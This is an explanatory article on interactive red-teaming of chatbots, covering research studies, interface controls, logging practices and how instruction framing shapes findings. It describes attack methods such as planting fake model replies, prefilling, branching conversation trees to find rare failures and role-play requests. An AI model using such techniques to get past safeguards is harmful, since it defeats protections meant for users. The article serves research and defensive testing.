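# Interactive red-teaming of language models through chat interfaces

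## What is interactive red-teaming of a language model?

Interactive red-teaming is a way of testing a language model by chatting with it and trying to make it fail. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Most people encounter one as a chatbot. The tester types a message into a web page, reads the reply and uses it to decide what to type next. The goal is to get a reply that the model's makers do not want, such as instructions for a crime or an insult aimed at an ethnic group.

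*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports a large exercise of this kind at Google, with 225 testers and 8,360 conversations. Each tester saw a message box beside instructions to make the chatbot break one specific rule, such as a ban on helping people get things that cause direct physical harm. The instructions also set how hard to push. At the top setting, the tester could beg, threaten or trick the chatbot, or try anything else they could think of.

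### Red-teaming and its neighbours

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations in which a "red" team attacked and a "blue" team defended. The practice spread to computer security, where a red team imitates a realistic attack on a system to find its weak points. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues adopt the definition in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Forum defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

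Red-teaming is deliberately probing an AI system to bring out behaviour its makers do not want. In interactive red-teaming, a person reads each reply before choosing the next message. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, use the name "interactive prompting" for testing in which a person learns from the model's behaviour and adapts to it, and they call it the most common form of red-teaming for generative AI. People who had done red-teaming in other fields told them that prompting alone leaves out much of what those fields had learned, especially that complex systems tend to fail through a mixture of human, technical and organisational causes. This complaint seems fair, because somebody typing to a chatbot learns very little about how the company decided to release it.

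A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes benchmarks as standardised and replicable, so that results are comparable over time and across models. Interactive probing loses most of that comparability because each message can depend on the model's previous reply, but it lets the tester follow up on behaviour that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark. Developers can also use the two methods in sequence. When Microsoft built Bing Chat, more than 50 of its specialists probed it in weekly sprints, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that the failures they found became starting points for larger datasets used to measure the same risks at scale.

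Unlike an ordinary user, a red-teamer is trying to get bad replies. Their messages may look the same, because red-teamers sometimes write innocent ones to test whether those can also lead to harm. Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another language model, to write and send the prompts. This software can also adapt to replies, so interactive red-teaming is distinguished by having a person read the replies and choose what to send next.

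### The parts of a conversation

A prompt is the text that goes into the model. In a chat, it includes the tester's message, the earlier conversation and, in most products, a system prompt. The system prompt contains instructions that whoever runs the system has placed before the conversation, and users usually can't see it. A turn is one message and the reply to it. Software can also reach a model without a chat window, through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send messages and get replies.

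A model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token that could come next, converts the scores to probabilities, and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, even though the model has not changed.

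Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If a token has score z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). In an invented case with only two possible first tokens, the one that opens a refusal has score 2 and the one that opens an answer has score 0. The refusal comes up about 88% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5, and 73% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token is drawn almost every time.

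A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output. One sort is trained refusal, in which developers train the model to answer certain kinds of request with a refusal, a reply that declines the request. Another is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's reply and blocks what it flags. A chatbot is therefore usually more than its model, and it matters whether the tester is probing the model or the whole chatbot. Before the Bing Chat sprints, more than 20 Microsoft specialists probed the underlying model, GPT-4, with none of Microsoft's own safeguards in place, and listed the risks they found. Later testers worked on the finished application with its safeguards and still found new risks.

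### What counts as a failure

Red-teaming exercises differ in how they decide which replies are failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study at the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, and had the testers pick the more harmful of two replies. In the Google exercise, raters judged each conversation against a written rule. This gave them a clearer standard, but they still disagreed. Some thought that a short story containing harmful stereotypes broke a rule against promoting them, while others thought that it only described them. They also disagreed about replies that listed stereotypes with a disclaimer.

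Specialists have the same trouble. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. Two found it hard to judge whether a model violates copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Another could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. Some replies open with a refusal but then supply the harmful material, and some prompts work once and then fail.

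A reply that looks dangerous but is useless is hard to classify. Suppose a tester asks how to build a bomb and the model gives made-up instructions that wouldn't work. This is a failure if the test is whether the safeguard held, but not if the test is whether anyone could use the text to do harm. Either standard is defensible, but anyone who counts failures has to choose one and state it, because the two standards will give different totals for the same conversations.

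### From classifiers to chatbots

People were trying to defeat language software interactively before chatbots could converse well. Their early targets were classifiers, programs that label text. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) takes its title from a 2016 scheme for writing secure software, which other researchers had adapted to language systems in 2017. Dinan and colleagues were also worried about hostile users, who had pushed the chatbot Tay into offensive output before its developers shut it down.

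The researchers began with a classifier trained to detect offensive comments using examples from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant anything that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points a round and had two tries at each point, so they could learn from the classifier's response and adjust. The second try made this a simple form of interactive probing. After each round of 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on those messages and had workers try to fool the new version.

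The feedback changed what people wrote. When workers wrote offensive messages without trying to beat a classifier, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. The share was 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Instead of swearing, workers used more figures of speech, negation, and remarks that are offensive only to readers with some knowledge of the world.

Retraining made the classifiers better at judging adversarial messages but slightly worse at judging the original Wikipedia comments. The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of the messages it flags that are actually offensive. On messages from all three adversarial rounds, the classifier that had gone through every round of retraining scored 67.6, while a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary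 offensive messages scored 41.8. On the original Wikipedia comments, the retrained classifier scored 78.0, down from 83.3 before any retraining.

The last classifier's score of 67.6 measures how well it handled attacks that people had written against its predecessors. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the newest classifier and the original one, so each repaired classifier necessarily scored zero on the next round's messages. The last classifier never faced a fresh round of single messages, and people who could see its responses might well have found new attacks.

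*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this loop into a public website. Visitors wrote an input, saw the model's prediction at once, and tried to find one that the model would get wrong and another person would get right. Other people then checked the examples. The site opened with four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, recognising sentiment, and recognising hate speech. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later let people add a task by writing only a short configuration file, from which the software generated the web page.

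Kiela and colleagues argued against fixed benchmarks. Within a year of its release, GLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, no longer separated good models from better ones, and models that outscored people on such tests still made mistakes on simple examples that a person could write in a minute. They held that for systems that deal with the public, the worst case matters more than the average one, and that asking people to try to cause errors is a good way to find it. They acknowledged that errors were getting harder to find, as fewer than one in ten of the crowdworkers' attempts in the later rounds of one earlier project produced a verified error.

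A classifier's mistakes are fairly easy to recognise because each input has a correct label, but a chatbot produces free text, and someone has to decide whether it is bad. Researchers moved from classifiers to chatbots with the Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset of 2021, for which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with three dialogue programs and tried to draw offensive replies out of them. Ganguli and colleagues report that the dataset has about 5,000 conversations, with models of 345 million to 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). Their own study the following year gathered nearly 39,000 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

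The public joined in red-teaming after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and other companies soon followed with their own chatbots. Singh and colleagues describe users posting the chatbots' surprising and harmful replies on social media while the companies set up internal red teams to look for similar replies. In August 2023, DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference, hosted a public event where visitors could probe models from leading developers.

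### How practitioners work in 2026

Single-turn tests were still the norm among the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed. Nineteen studied single-turn prompts, where the tester sends one message and the model gives one reply. Only three worked with conversations of several turns.

Their view of the task helps to explain this. Twenty of the 22 described red-teaming as a search through all possible prompts, which are too numerous to try. On that view, the goals are to improve coverage, variety and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. An attempt may be one prompt or a whole conversation, so the rate means little unless the unit is stated. The remaining two came from language processing and treated red-teaming as detecting bad content, with categories of harm fixed in advance.

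Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, and so adopted someone else's definition of harm. They seldom questioned it, though one participant discarded 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Four gathered material from people in live conversation with models. One of the four had run competitions, one of which produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop on how to test at the scale developers need while keeping human expertise and the testers' well-being at the centre.

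Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners overlook context, the type of interaction and particular users. They build tests without considering where people will use the system. They judge replies in isolation, although harm can build up over a long exchange. They also assume a generic user, so they don't ask whether a reply that is harmless to most adults might be bad for a child. None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming.

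The sample limits how far the counts generalize. The researchers recruited people connected with public datasets, fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and only three of the sixteen industry practitioners they invited agreed to talk. People who publish datasets have a good reason to prefer single prompts, which others can run again on a new model. Nineteen out of 22 is therefore poor evidence about how testers inside companies work. The omissions are harder to explain by the sample alone, since a tester using a chat window can easily make two of them. Reading each reply makes the tester attend to the interaction, but someone still has to specify a particular user and place of use in the task.

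## How does a red-teaming interface work, and what does each control change?

Suppose an online shoe shop runs a support chatbot with an instruction in its system prompt never to promise a refund. A tester checks whether it will promise one anyway by typing that her boots split on the first day and asking for her money back. Most of what happens next is the same in any chat product, but a red-teaming interface adds some controls and a better log.

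### From the browser to the log

The browser sends the message to the shop's server. The server finds the earlier turns of the conversation, puts the system prompt in front of them and adds the new message at the end. It then sends the whole list to the model, usually through an API run by the company that made the model. Each entry has a label showing who wrote it, so that the model can distinguish the shop's instructions from the customer's messages and its own earlier replies.

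The model processes the list as one long text and samples a reply token by token. Many current models write some reasoning first, which the tester may never see. On Claude Opus 5, for example, the API omits the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. The reply usually streams, meaning the server sends each piece of text as soon as the model produces it.

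Starting with the Claude 4 models, a filter can end a reply partway through if it detects a possible breach of policy, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Some of the text may already be on the tester's screen by then.

The tester can therefore fail to get an answer for several reasons. In Anthropic's API, a refusal that the model writes arrives as ordinary text, while a reply that a filter stops carries the stop reason "refusal". The API can also reject a request with an error code because the input failed a check. A simple chat page might show all three as "Sorry, I can't help with that", but they are different findings. If the filter stopped the reply, the model may well have been complying, in which case the shop would be relying on the filter alone.

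Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how developers can also send requests blocked by the filters to another Claude model. Inspect, testing software from UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), accepts up to three substitute models and tries them in order. A tester may therefore think she is probing the newest model when she is reading replies from an older one, so the log has to record which model answered.

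Once the reply is complete, the server adds it to the conversation and saves the record. The process repeats when the tester sends her next message.

### The model starts afresh at every turn

The model retains nothing from earlier turns, so its only information about the conversation is the list of messages in the current request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation every time, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes requests to its own API the same way.

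This is why a tester can edit a conversation. If the server changes an earlier message in the list, the model continues from the changed version as though the original had never existed. The tester can go back to her first message, replace the split boots with boots in the wrong size, and get a reply to that instead. If the interface keeps both versions, the conversation has two branches.

Both companies also offer to store the conversation, so the developer sends only the new message. The model still needs the earlier turns, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens even when the developer sends only a reference to the previous response.

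Anthropic has recently restricted editing on its newest models. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the API returns an error if a stored piece of the model's reasoning is sent back with any change to the system prompt, tools or messages that preceded it. The rule is meant to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train rival models. It applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

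A tester should still be able to cut the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently, because the same text still precedes the remaining reasoning. Changing the system prompt halfway through, or rewriting an early message while keeping the later replies, causes an error. Developers can avoid the error by having the API remove the affected reasoning, but then the tester can't be sure whether the edit or the missing reasoning changed the model's reply.

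The list can also be shorter than the conversation on the screen. In a long session, some software replaces older turns with a summary to save space. The tester can still scroll up and read her first message in full, but the model receives only the summary.

### What each control shows, and who has it

An ordinary user of a model has only the controls on the product's page. A developer using the API can write the system prompt and the conversation history. The owner holds the model's parameters and can also remove the filters or retrain the model. Anyone who downloads a model with public parameters has nearly the same control over their own copy.

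The shop's customers may be unable to trigger a failure that the tester found with a developer's access. The failure could still be harmful, because developer accounts are widely available and somebody who wants help with a crime can open one. The company that made the model therefore can't reasonably ignore a failure that requires removing the shop's system prompt, even though the shop can.

The simplest control is a regenerate button, which asks the model for another reply to the same list of messages. It helps the tester see whether a reply was typical. A chatbot that promises a refund in one reply out of ten has a different problem from one that promises it every time. Consumer chatbots commonly have this button too. Some interfaces show only the latest reply, but the log needs to keep the discarded ones too.

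Temperature controls how often the model gives replies other than its most likely one. If the model usually refuses a request, a tester would find the occasional reply that complies sooner at a higher temperature, but would overestimate how often users get such replies at a lower temperature.

Consumer chatbots rarely offer a temperature setting, and developers are losing it too. Anthropic says the API returns an error for any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 5, as it does on Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports the same kind of error from GPT-5 nano, although another model in the family accepted the setting. Opus 5 has an "effort" setting with five levels, which affects how much the model reasons before it replies, but it can't replace temperature because it doesn't directly control how random the sampling is.

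An editable system prompt lets the tester check how far a failure depends on the instructions. The tester can delete the line about refunds and try the same messages again. If the chatbot promises refunds just as often without the line, the line wasn't affecting that failure. Developers can edit the system prompt but customers can't, although some consumer chatbots let users add standing instructions alongside it. On several recent Claude models, developers can also insert a new system instruction partway through a conversation, and Anthropic gives it the same authority as the original one.

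The tester can edit one of her earlier messages to help find out which words mattered. For example, she can keep the complaint about the boots and remove only the claim that she is a lawyer. Replies vary by chance, so she needs several to each version before she compares them. Many consumer chatbots let users edit their messages.

Editing the model's replies is much more powerful, and it normally requires developer access. Anthropic notes that the earlier replies in a conversation needn't have come from Claude. The tester can write a reply in which the chatbot agrees that the boots were faulty, then see whether it promises a refund. On some models, a developer can also write the first words of the next reply and have the model finish it. Editing can save the tester ten turns of persuasion, but a customer would have to persuade the chatbot, and perhaps nobody could. The log should therefore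 mark every line that the tester wrote for the model.

Some interfaces show several replies side by side. If they all come from one model, the tester sees how much its replies vary. When each comes from a different model, the tester needs several replies from each to tell differences between the models from chance variation. Ganguli and colleagues showed their testers two replies from the same model at every turn. A developer can easily build such a page, but users of consumer chatbots see paired replies only when the company decides to show them.

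The person who runs the interface can also hide which model is answering. Ganguli and colleagues assigned models to testers at random and didn't tell them which they had. A tester who knew she had the model with the strongest safeguards might give up sooner, or be more impressed by a minor failure. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, similarly hid the names of two models until the visitor had voted. Ordinary users can't hide the model's identity from themselves, but they often don't know its exact version anyway.

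Loom, an interface that displays a text as a tree, takes branching furthest. A pseudonymous researcher called Janus first built it for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. At any point the user can ask for several continuations, follow one, and later return to follow another. A tester can see at a glance where the conversations that went wrong split from the others. Consumer chatbots that let users edit messages often keep the old versions, which also makes a tree, but they show one branch at a time. Generating many continuations at every point generally requires developer access or a downloaded model.

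A conversation tree makes it much easier to find failures that rarely occur in a single conversation. Suppose a failure requires a suitable reply from the model at each of four turns, and one reply in five is suitable. A single conversation reaches the failure with probability 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If the tester generates five replies at each turn and continues from a suitable one, the chance that at least one is suitable is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, at each turn, and the chance of finding one at all four turns is about 20%. The transcript of the successful branch looks the same in both cases, so a reader needs the rest of the tree to tell whether the tester was lucky or selective.

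### Building a chat page

Most of these controls take little work to build. Abid, Abdalla and colleagues (2019) introduced *Gradio*, a free software package that lets people use a model through a web page. They had interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers, who said it was very hard to make a model available to the doctors and other specialists they worked with. The model stays on the researcher's own computer, and the specialist opens a link to it in a browser. The specialist can click a button to flag a wrong answer, which sends the input and output back to the researcher with an optional message.

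Abid and colleagues tried it with a researcher and a cardiologist who had developed a model to detect pacemakers in ultrasound images. Setting up the page took about ten minutes. The cardiologist had supplied data for the model but had never used it, and he started trying to make it fail without being asked. He painted over a pacemaker, and the model correctly changed its answer. Then he found that flipping an image often led to mistakes.

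This was one pair of users over a short time, so it is weak evidence of how useful Gradio is, but it shows how readily an expert can start probing a model once he has a page for it. The record was also incomplete, because the cardiologist usually left the message blank when he flagged a mistake, so the researcher received the image but not the doctor's thoughts about it.

Gradio now has a ready-made chat page. The builder writes one function, which receives the new message and the conversation so far and returns a reply. In outline, a page for red-teaming needs little more than this:

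```
function reply(message, history, system_prompt, temperature):
    request = system_prompt + history + message
    answer = empty text
    for each piece from model(request, temperature):
        answer = answer + piece
        show answer on the page
    save time, model version, request, temperature, answer

page = ChatInterface(reply)
add to page: text box for system_prompt
add to page: slider for temperature
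turn on: editing of past messages, flag button
launch page
```

The text box, slider and flag button are standard parts in Gradio's current guide, and editing is a single setting in its *ChatInterface* reference. The temperature slider is useful only with a model that accepts that setting. Building the interface takes about as little work in Streamlit, another free package for making web pages. The example in Streamlit's *Build a basic LLM chat app* has fewer than 50 lines, and it too sends the whole list of messages to the model at each turn. Another Streamlit tutorial, *Validate and edit chat responses*, builds a page where people can rewrite the model's replies. The page is meant for collecting corrections, but a red-teamer could use it to plant a false reply.

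The "save" line in the outline is needed because Gradio's own storage doesn't give the researcher a record of every attempt. Gradio writes a conversation to a file only when a tester flags a reply in it, but the researcher needs the failed attempts too in order to calculate an attack success rate. Gradio can also keep each person's past conversations, but it stores them in that person's browser, where the researcher can't use them.

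Reply speed also affects how many turns a tester can complete. By default, a Gradio chat page handles one submission at a time, so ten testers sharing a page have to wait for one another. A tester who needs 20 seconds to read a reply and type the next message completes 144 turns an hour when replies take 5 seconds, but only 60 when they take 40.

### What the log has to keep

A failure is repeatable if someone else can put the model in the same situation and ask it again. The reply may differ because of sampling, but they can find out how often the failure recurs. The table shows an invented example of a record that would allow this for the shoe shop.

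| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 October 2026, 14:05 UTC | The company may change its filters later |
| Model that answered | claude-opus-5, no substitute used | A blocked request can go to another model |
| Access | API, with the shop's own filter switched off | Customers would meet the filter |
| System prompt | Full text, including the line on refunds | The failure may depend on one sentence |
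| Settings | Temperature 1, effort high, limit of 4,000 tokens | They change which replies are likely |
| Transcript | Every message, with edits and discarded replies | The number of tries affects what a success means |
| How the reply ended | Normally | A filter may have cut it short |
| Sender | A person typing | Software can send far more messages |
| Tester's aim | Get a refund promised without proof of purchase | It shows what counted as success |
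| Rating | 4 out of 4, broke the rule on refunds | Others can check the judgement |

Logs should record the actual value of each setting, not just the word "default". According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't specify a reasoning setting runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5. Two logs that both list default settings could therefore come from quite different tests.

The tester should write down her aim before she starts. Ganguli and colleagues asked testers for a short description of the planned attack in advance, mainly to encourage them to be creative and keep to one topic. A written aim also prevents a tester who set out to get a refund from later claiming that she was looking for a rude reply. The rude reply is still worth reporting as an accidental finding.

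Even a complete record has limits. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a website where people compete to break language models. During that time, the models behind some challenges changed, partly because companies had retired the old ones. The logs held the time, input, output and success of each attempt, but not whether a person or a program had sent the messages, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer this from things like timing and volume. Recording the type of sender would have saved them much of that work.

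On four recent Claude models, only the account that produced the model's reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. If another laboratory replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, according to Anthropic. The second laboratory would then be testing slightly different conditions and might not notice.

Testers should keep their own record of each conversation rather than rely on the company that runs the API. OpenAI deletes stored responses after 30 days by default, unless they belong to a saved conversation. Anthropic's storage feature, which is still in beta, deletes conversations within an hour of their last use.

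People often keep only a screenshot of a test. If the shop's chatbot promises a refund, the screenshot shows the promise and perhaps the message before it, but not the system prompt, the settings or, usually, the exact model. It also leaves out any replies the tester discarded and anything earlier in the conversation, where she may have spent twenty messages steering the chatbot toward the promise. If her interface lets her edit the model's replies, she could have typed the promise herself. The shop would be right to investigate, but it couldn't use the screenshot alone to repeat the test or check whether a fix had worked.

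### Three interfaces compared

The interface that Ganguli and colleagues built, Crucible and a typical consumer chatbot give a tester quite different things.

| | Research interface (Ganguli and colleagues) | Competition platform (Crucible) | Typical consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Web chat | Web chat or API | Web page or app |
| Task | Make the assistant behave badly, on a topic the tester chooses | Solve a set challenge, such as extracting protected information | None |
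| Model | Random and hidden from the tester | Fixed by the challenge, though some changed over time | Picked from a menu or by the company |
| Who judges success | The tester, from 0 to 4 | The platform, which confirms a success with a signed code | Nobody, apart from a thumbs up or down |
| Record for later study | Conversations, choices between replies, and ratings | Every input and output, with time and success | The user's chat history, while the company keeps its own logs |

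The consumer chatbot has the poorest record of the three, but it has the system prompt and filters that the public encounters. It therefore makes sense to look for failures with developer access, where the controls are better, and then try them again in the chatbot.

The easiest interface and the most powerful one may also be different programs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by someone who entered a red-teaming contest at DEF CON in 2024. Entrants could submit their findings through Crucible's web page or through Inspect. The writer found Crucible easiest, but thought Inspect's automatic testing was a huge boost to anyone willing to learn it. The contest's model was slow to reply, which made it hard to try new prompts. The writer stopped after finding eight prompts that worked and sent in a report, but the judges asked for twenty.

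## How do the task, the instructions and the choice of testers affect what is found?

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise decide what to ask for, whom to recruit and how to pay them. Anthropic's 2022 study is useful for seeing how much these choices matter, because Ganguli and colleagues published their instructions and data and wrote frankly about what they had missed.

### Anthropic's 2022 study

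Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a freelancing site. They asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversation. The instructions suggested a few topics, encouraged creativity and discouraged obvious swearing. Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack and then talked with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could go on to do more.

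Showing workers two replies at each turn gave them more chances to see a harmful one. If one reply in ten is harmful, a worker who sees one reply per turn has a 34% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply over four turns, and a worker who sees two has a 57% chance. Success rates from this interface are therefore probably higher than an ordinary user would get with the same messages. The workers' choices also served as training data for a second model that rates how harmless a reply is.

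The assistant was one of twelve models, in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt, to make it behave like a chatbot.
- The prompted model had learned from 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies at each turn, and the worker saw the two that the scorer rated least harmful.
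- The fourth type had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant training the model to write replies that the scorer rates highly.

The workers produced 38,961 attacks, each a single conversation. Nearly half were against the largest prompted model, because the researchers needed those conversations to train the scorer. About 35% of attacks succeeded by the workers' own ratings. Ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, with more 0s than 4s.

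Ganguli and colleagues compared the models by the workers' ratings and by the scorer's rating of the worst reply in each conversation. By the workers' ratings, the rejection-sampling models were the hardest to break, the prompted models were no harder to break than the plain ones, and size made no clear difference. By the scorer's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, and the largest did as well as the rejection-sampling models. The other three types showed no trend with size. The rejection-sampling models tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

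The paper's summary of its findings begins with the result that larger RLHF models were safer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the summary suggests. The result depends on the scorer, and the researchers had trained the RLHF models to score well on it, so they expected good scores, as they acknowledge. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to, and their ratings showed no such trend.

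The result about prompting surprised the researchers because the same 14 examples had made models noticeably less toxic in their earlier work, which used a fixed set of test prompts. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than a person in conversation. If so, a safeguard that performs well on a benchmark can do very little against someone trying to get past it.

### How far the raters agreed

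The workers rated their own attacks, so Ganguli and colleagues had other people check a sample of 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers rated each attack on the same scale from 0 to 4.

They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match if the raters assigned the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

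Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.32 for the original worker and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or a 4 as a success. Some of that rise probably comes from the change of scale itself, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 against a 4. Without the original worker, the yes-or-no kappa was 0.55.

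If two raters each call 35% of attacks successful, they would agree by chance on about 54% of conversations (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 then means that they actually agree on about 77%, and disagree on nearly one in four about whether the attack worked. A gap of a few points between two success rates could easily come from using different raters.

### What the design missed

About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at it than others. To check whether this had distorted their comparison of the models, Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for each worker's ability, the harmfulness of the planned attack and the recruitment site. The main results held, but the adjustment can't make up for attacks that those 50 people never thought of.

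Payment by the task also affected the data. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each task of five conversations. They could complete at least two tasks an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage, then $15. Faster workers earned more, and some saved time by repeatedly asking for an insulting term for some kind of person, beginning with a given letter, and changing only the person and the letter. A worker can produce dozens of attacks this way with almost no thought, and each one counts toward the total of 38,961. The 17 workers from Upwork earned $20 an hour, so they did not have the same reason to hurry.

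Nobody tried to get harmful computer code from the models, although their training data included Python programs. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. They say the right balance between loose and specific instructions is unclear.

A second, more striking gap is that the released data contains no attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's staff found in informal testing that such requests could get harmful replies from the RLHF model. Their absence from such a large dataset is good evidence that the number of attacks is a poor measure of their variety.

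Some workers asked for things they may not have been able to judge, such as instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug. The researchers didn't know whether these workers understood enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from nonsense, so a rating of 4 out of 4 on such an attack means only that the reply looked bad to the worker.

The three reviewers also labelled each sampled attack with up to two of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating. Attacks about lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they are less obvious than a request for a slur. Reviewers also often used the label "Other", which suggests that a list of topics drawn up in advance would have missed some of what the workers found.

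### What happens when only the instructions change

Ganguli and colleagues used one set of instructions, so their study can't show what the same workers would have found with another. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked at this directly in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. In psychology, the framing effect means that people make different choices when the same problem is worded differently.

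In a review of 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the expertise required and the time allowed, which ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions defined every category of harm in detail, while others didn't specify what counted as harmful. Two exercises could test the same system for the same kind of harm but give testers almost completely different tasks.

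Feffer and colleagues started with five real sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022. A language model wrote nine versions of each, naming three risks (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, for a total of 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked about making a specific poison.

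An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts for each set and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. It revised its prompts based on how the targets responded. Another model scored the replies on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The researchers removed faulty replies, which left 20,812 attacks. The table shows the share of these that succeeded.

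| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | How the property varied |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the risk | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% | The researchers set it |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | They measured it after rewriting |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | It came with the template |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | It came with the template |

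The effect of specificity differed between the risks, which the averages don't show. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became narrower. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals.

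Attackers given a broad instruction can drift toward whatever output is easiest to get, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better exercise. An organiser worried about poisons learns more from a 5% success rate on poisons than from a 14% success rate on physical harm of any sort.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than those for specificity. Each template had examples in either all nine of its versions or none, so the comparison is between different organisations' instructions, which also differ in many other ways. The effect of definitions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The result for length is doubtful for a similar reason, and the order of short and long instructions reverses once the analysis adjusts for the template, the risk and the target. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on all three properties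 is observational.

More importantly, models played the attacker with all 45 sets of instructions, so any effect on human testers is an inference. Language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, even changes in formatting that carry no meaning. People have other weaknesses, such as skimming long instructions and getting bored with narrow tasks. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable model as the attacker. This makes the result more convincing for models, but it doesn't show that the result holds for people.

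For automated attackers, at least, the choice of risk mattered a good deal. Changing the risk typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate published without its instructions can't be interpreted. This seems right for human exercises too, even without an experiment on people, because a reader who doesn't know what the testers were looking for can't tell what a low rate means.

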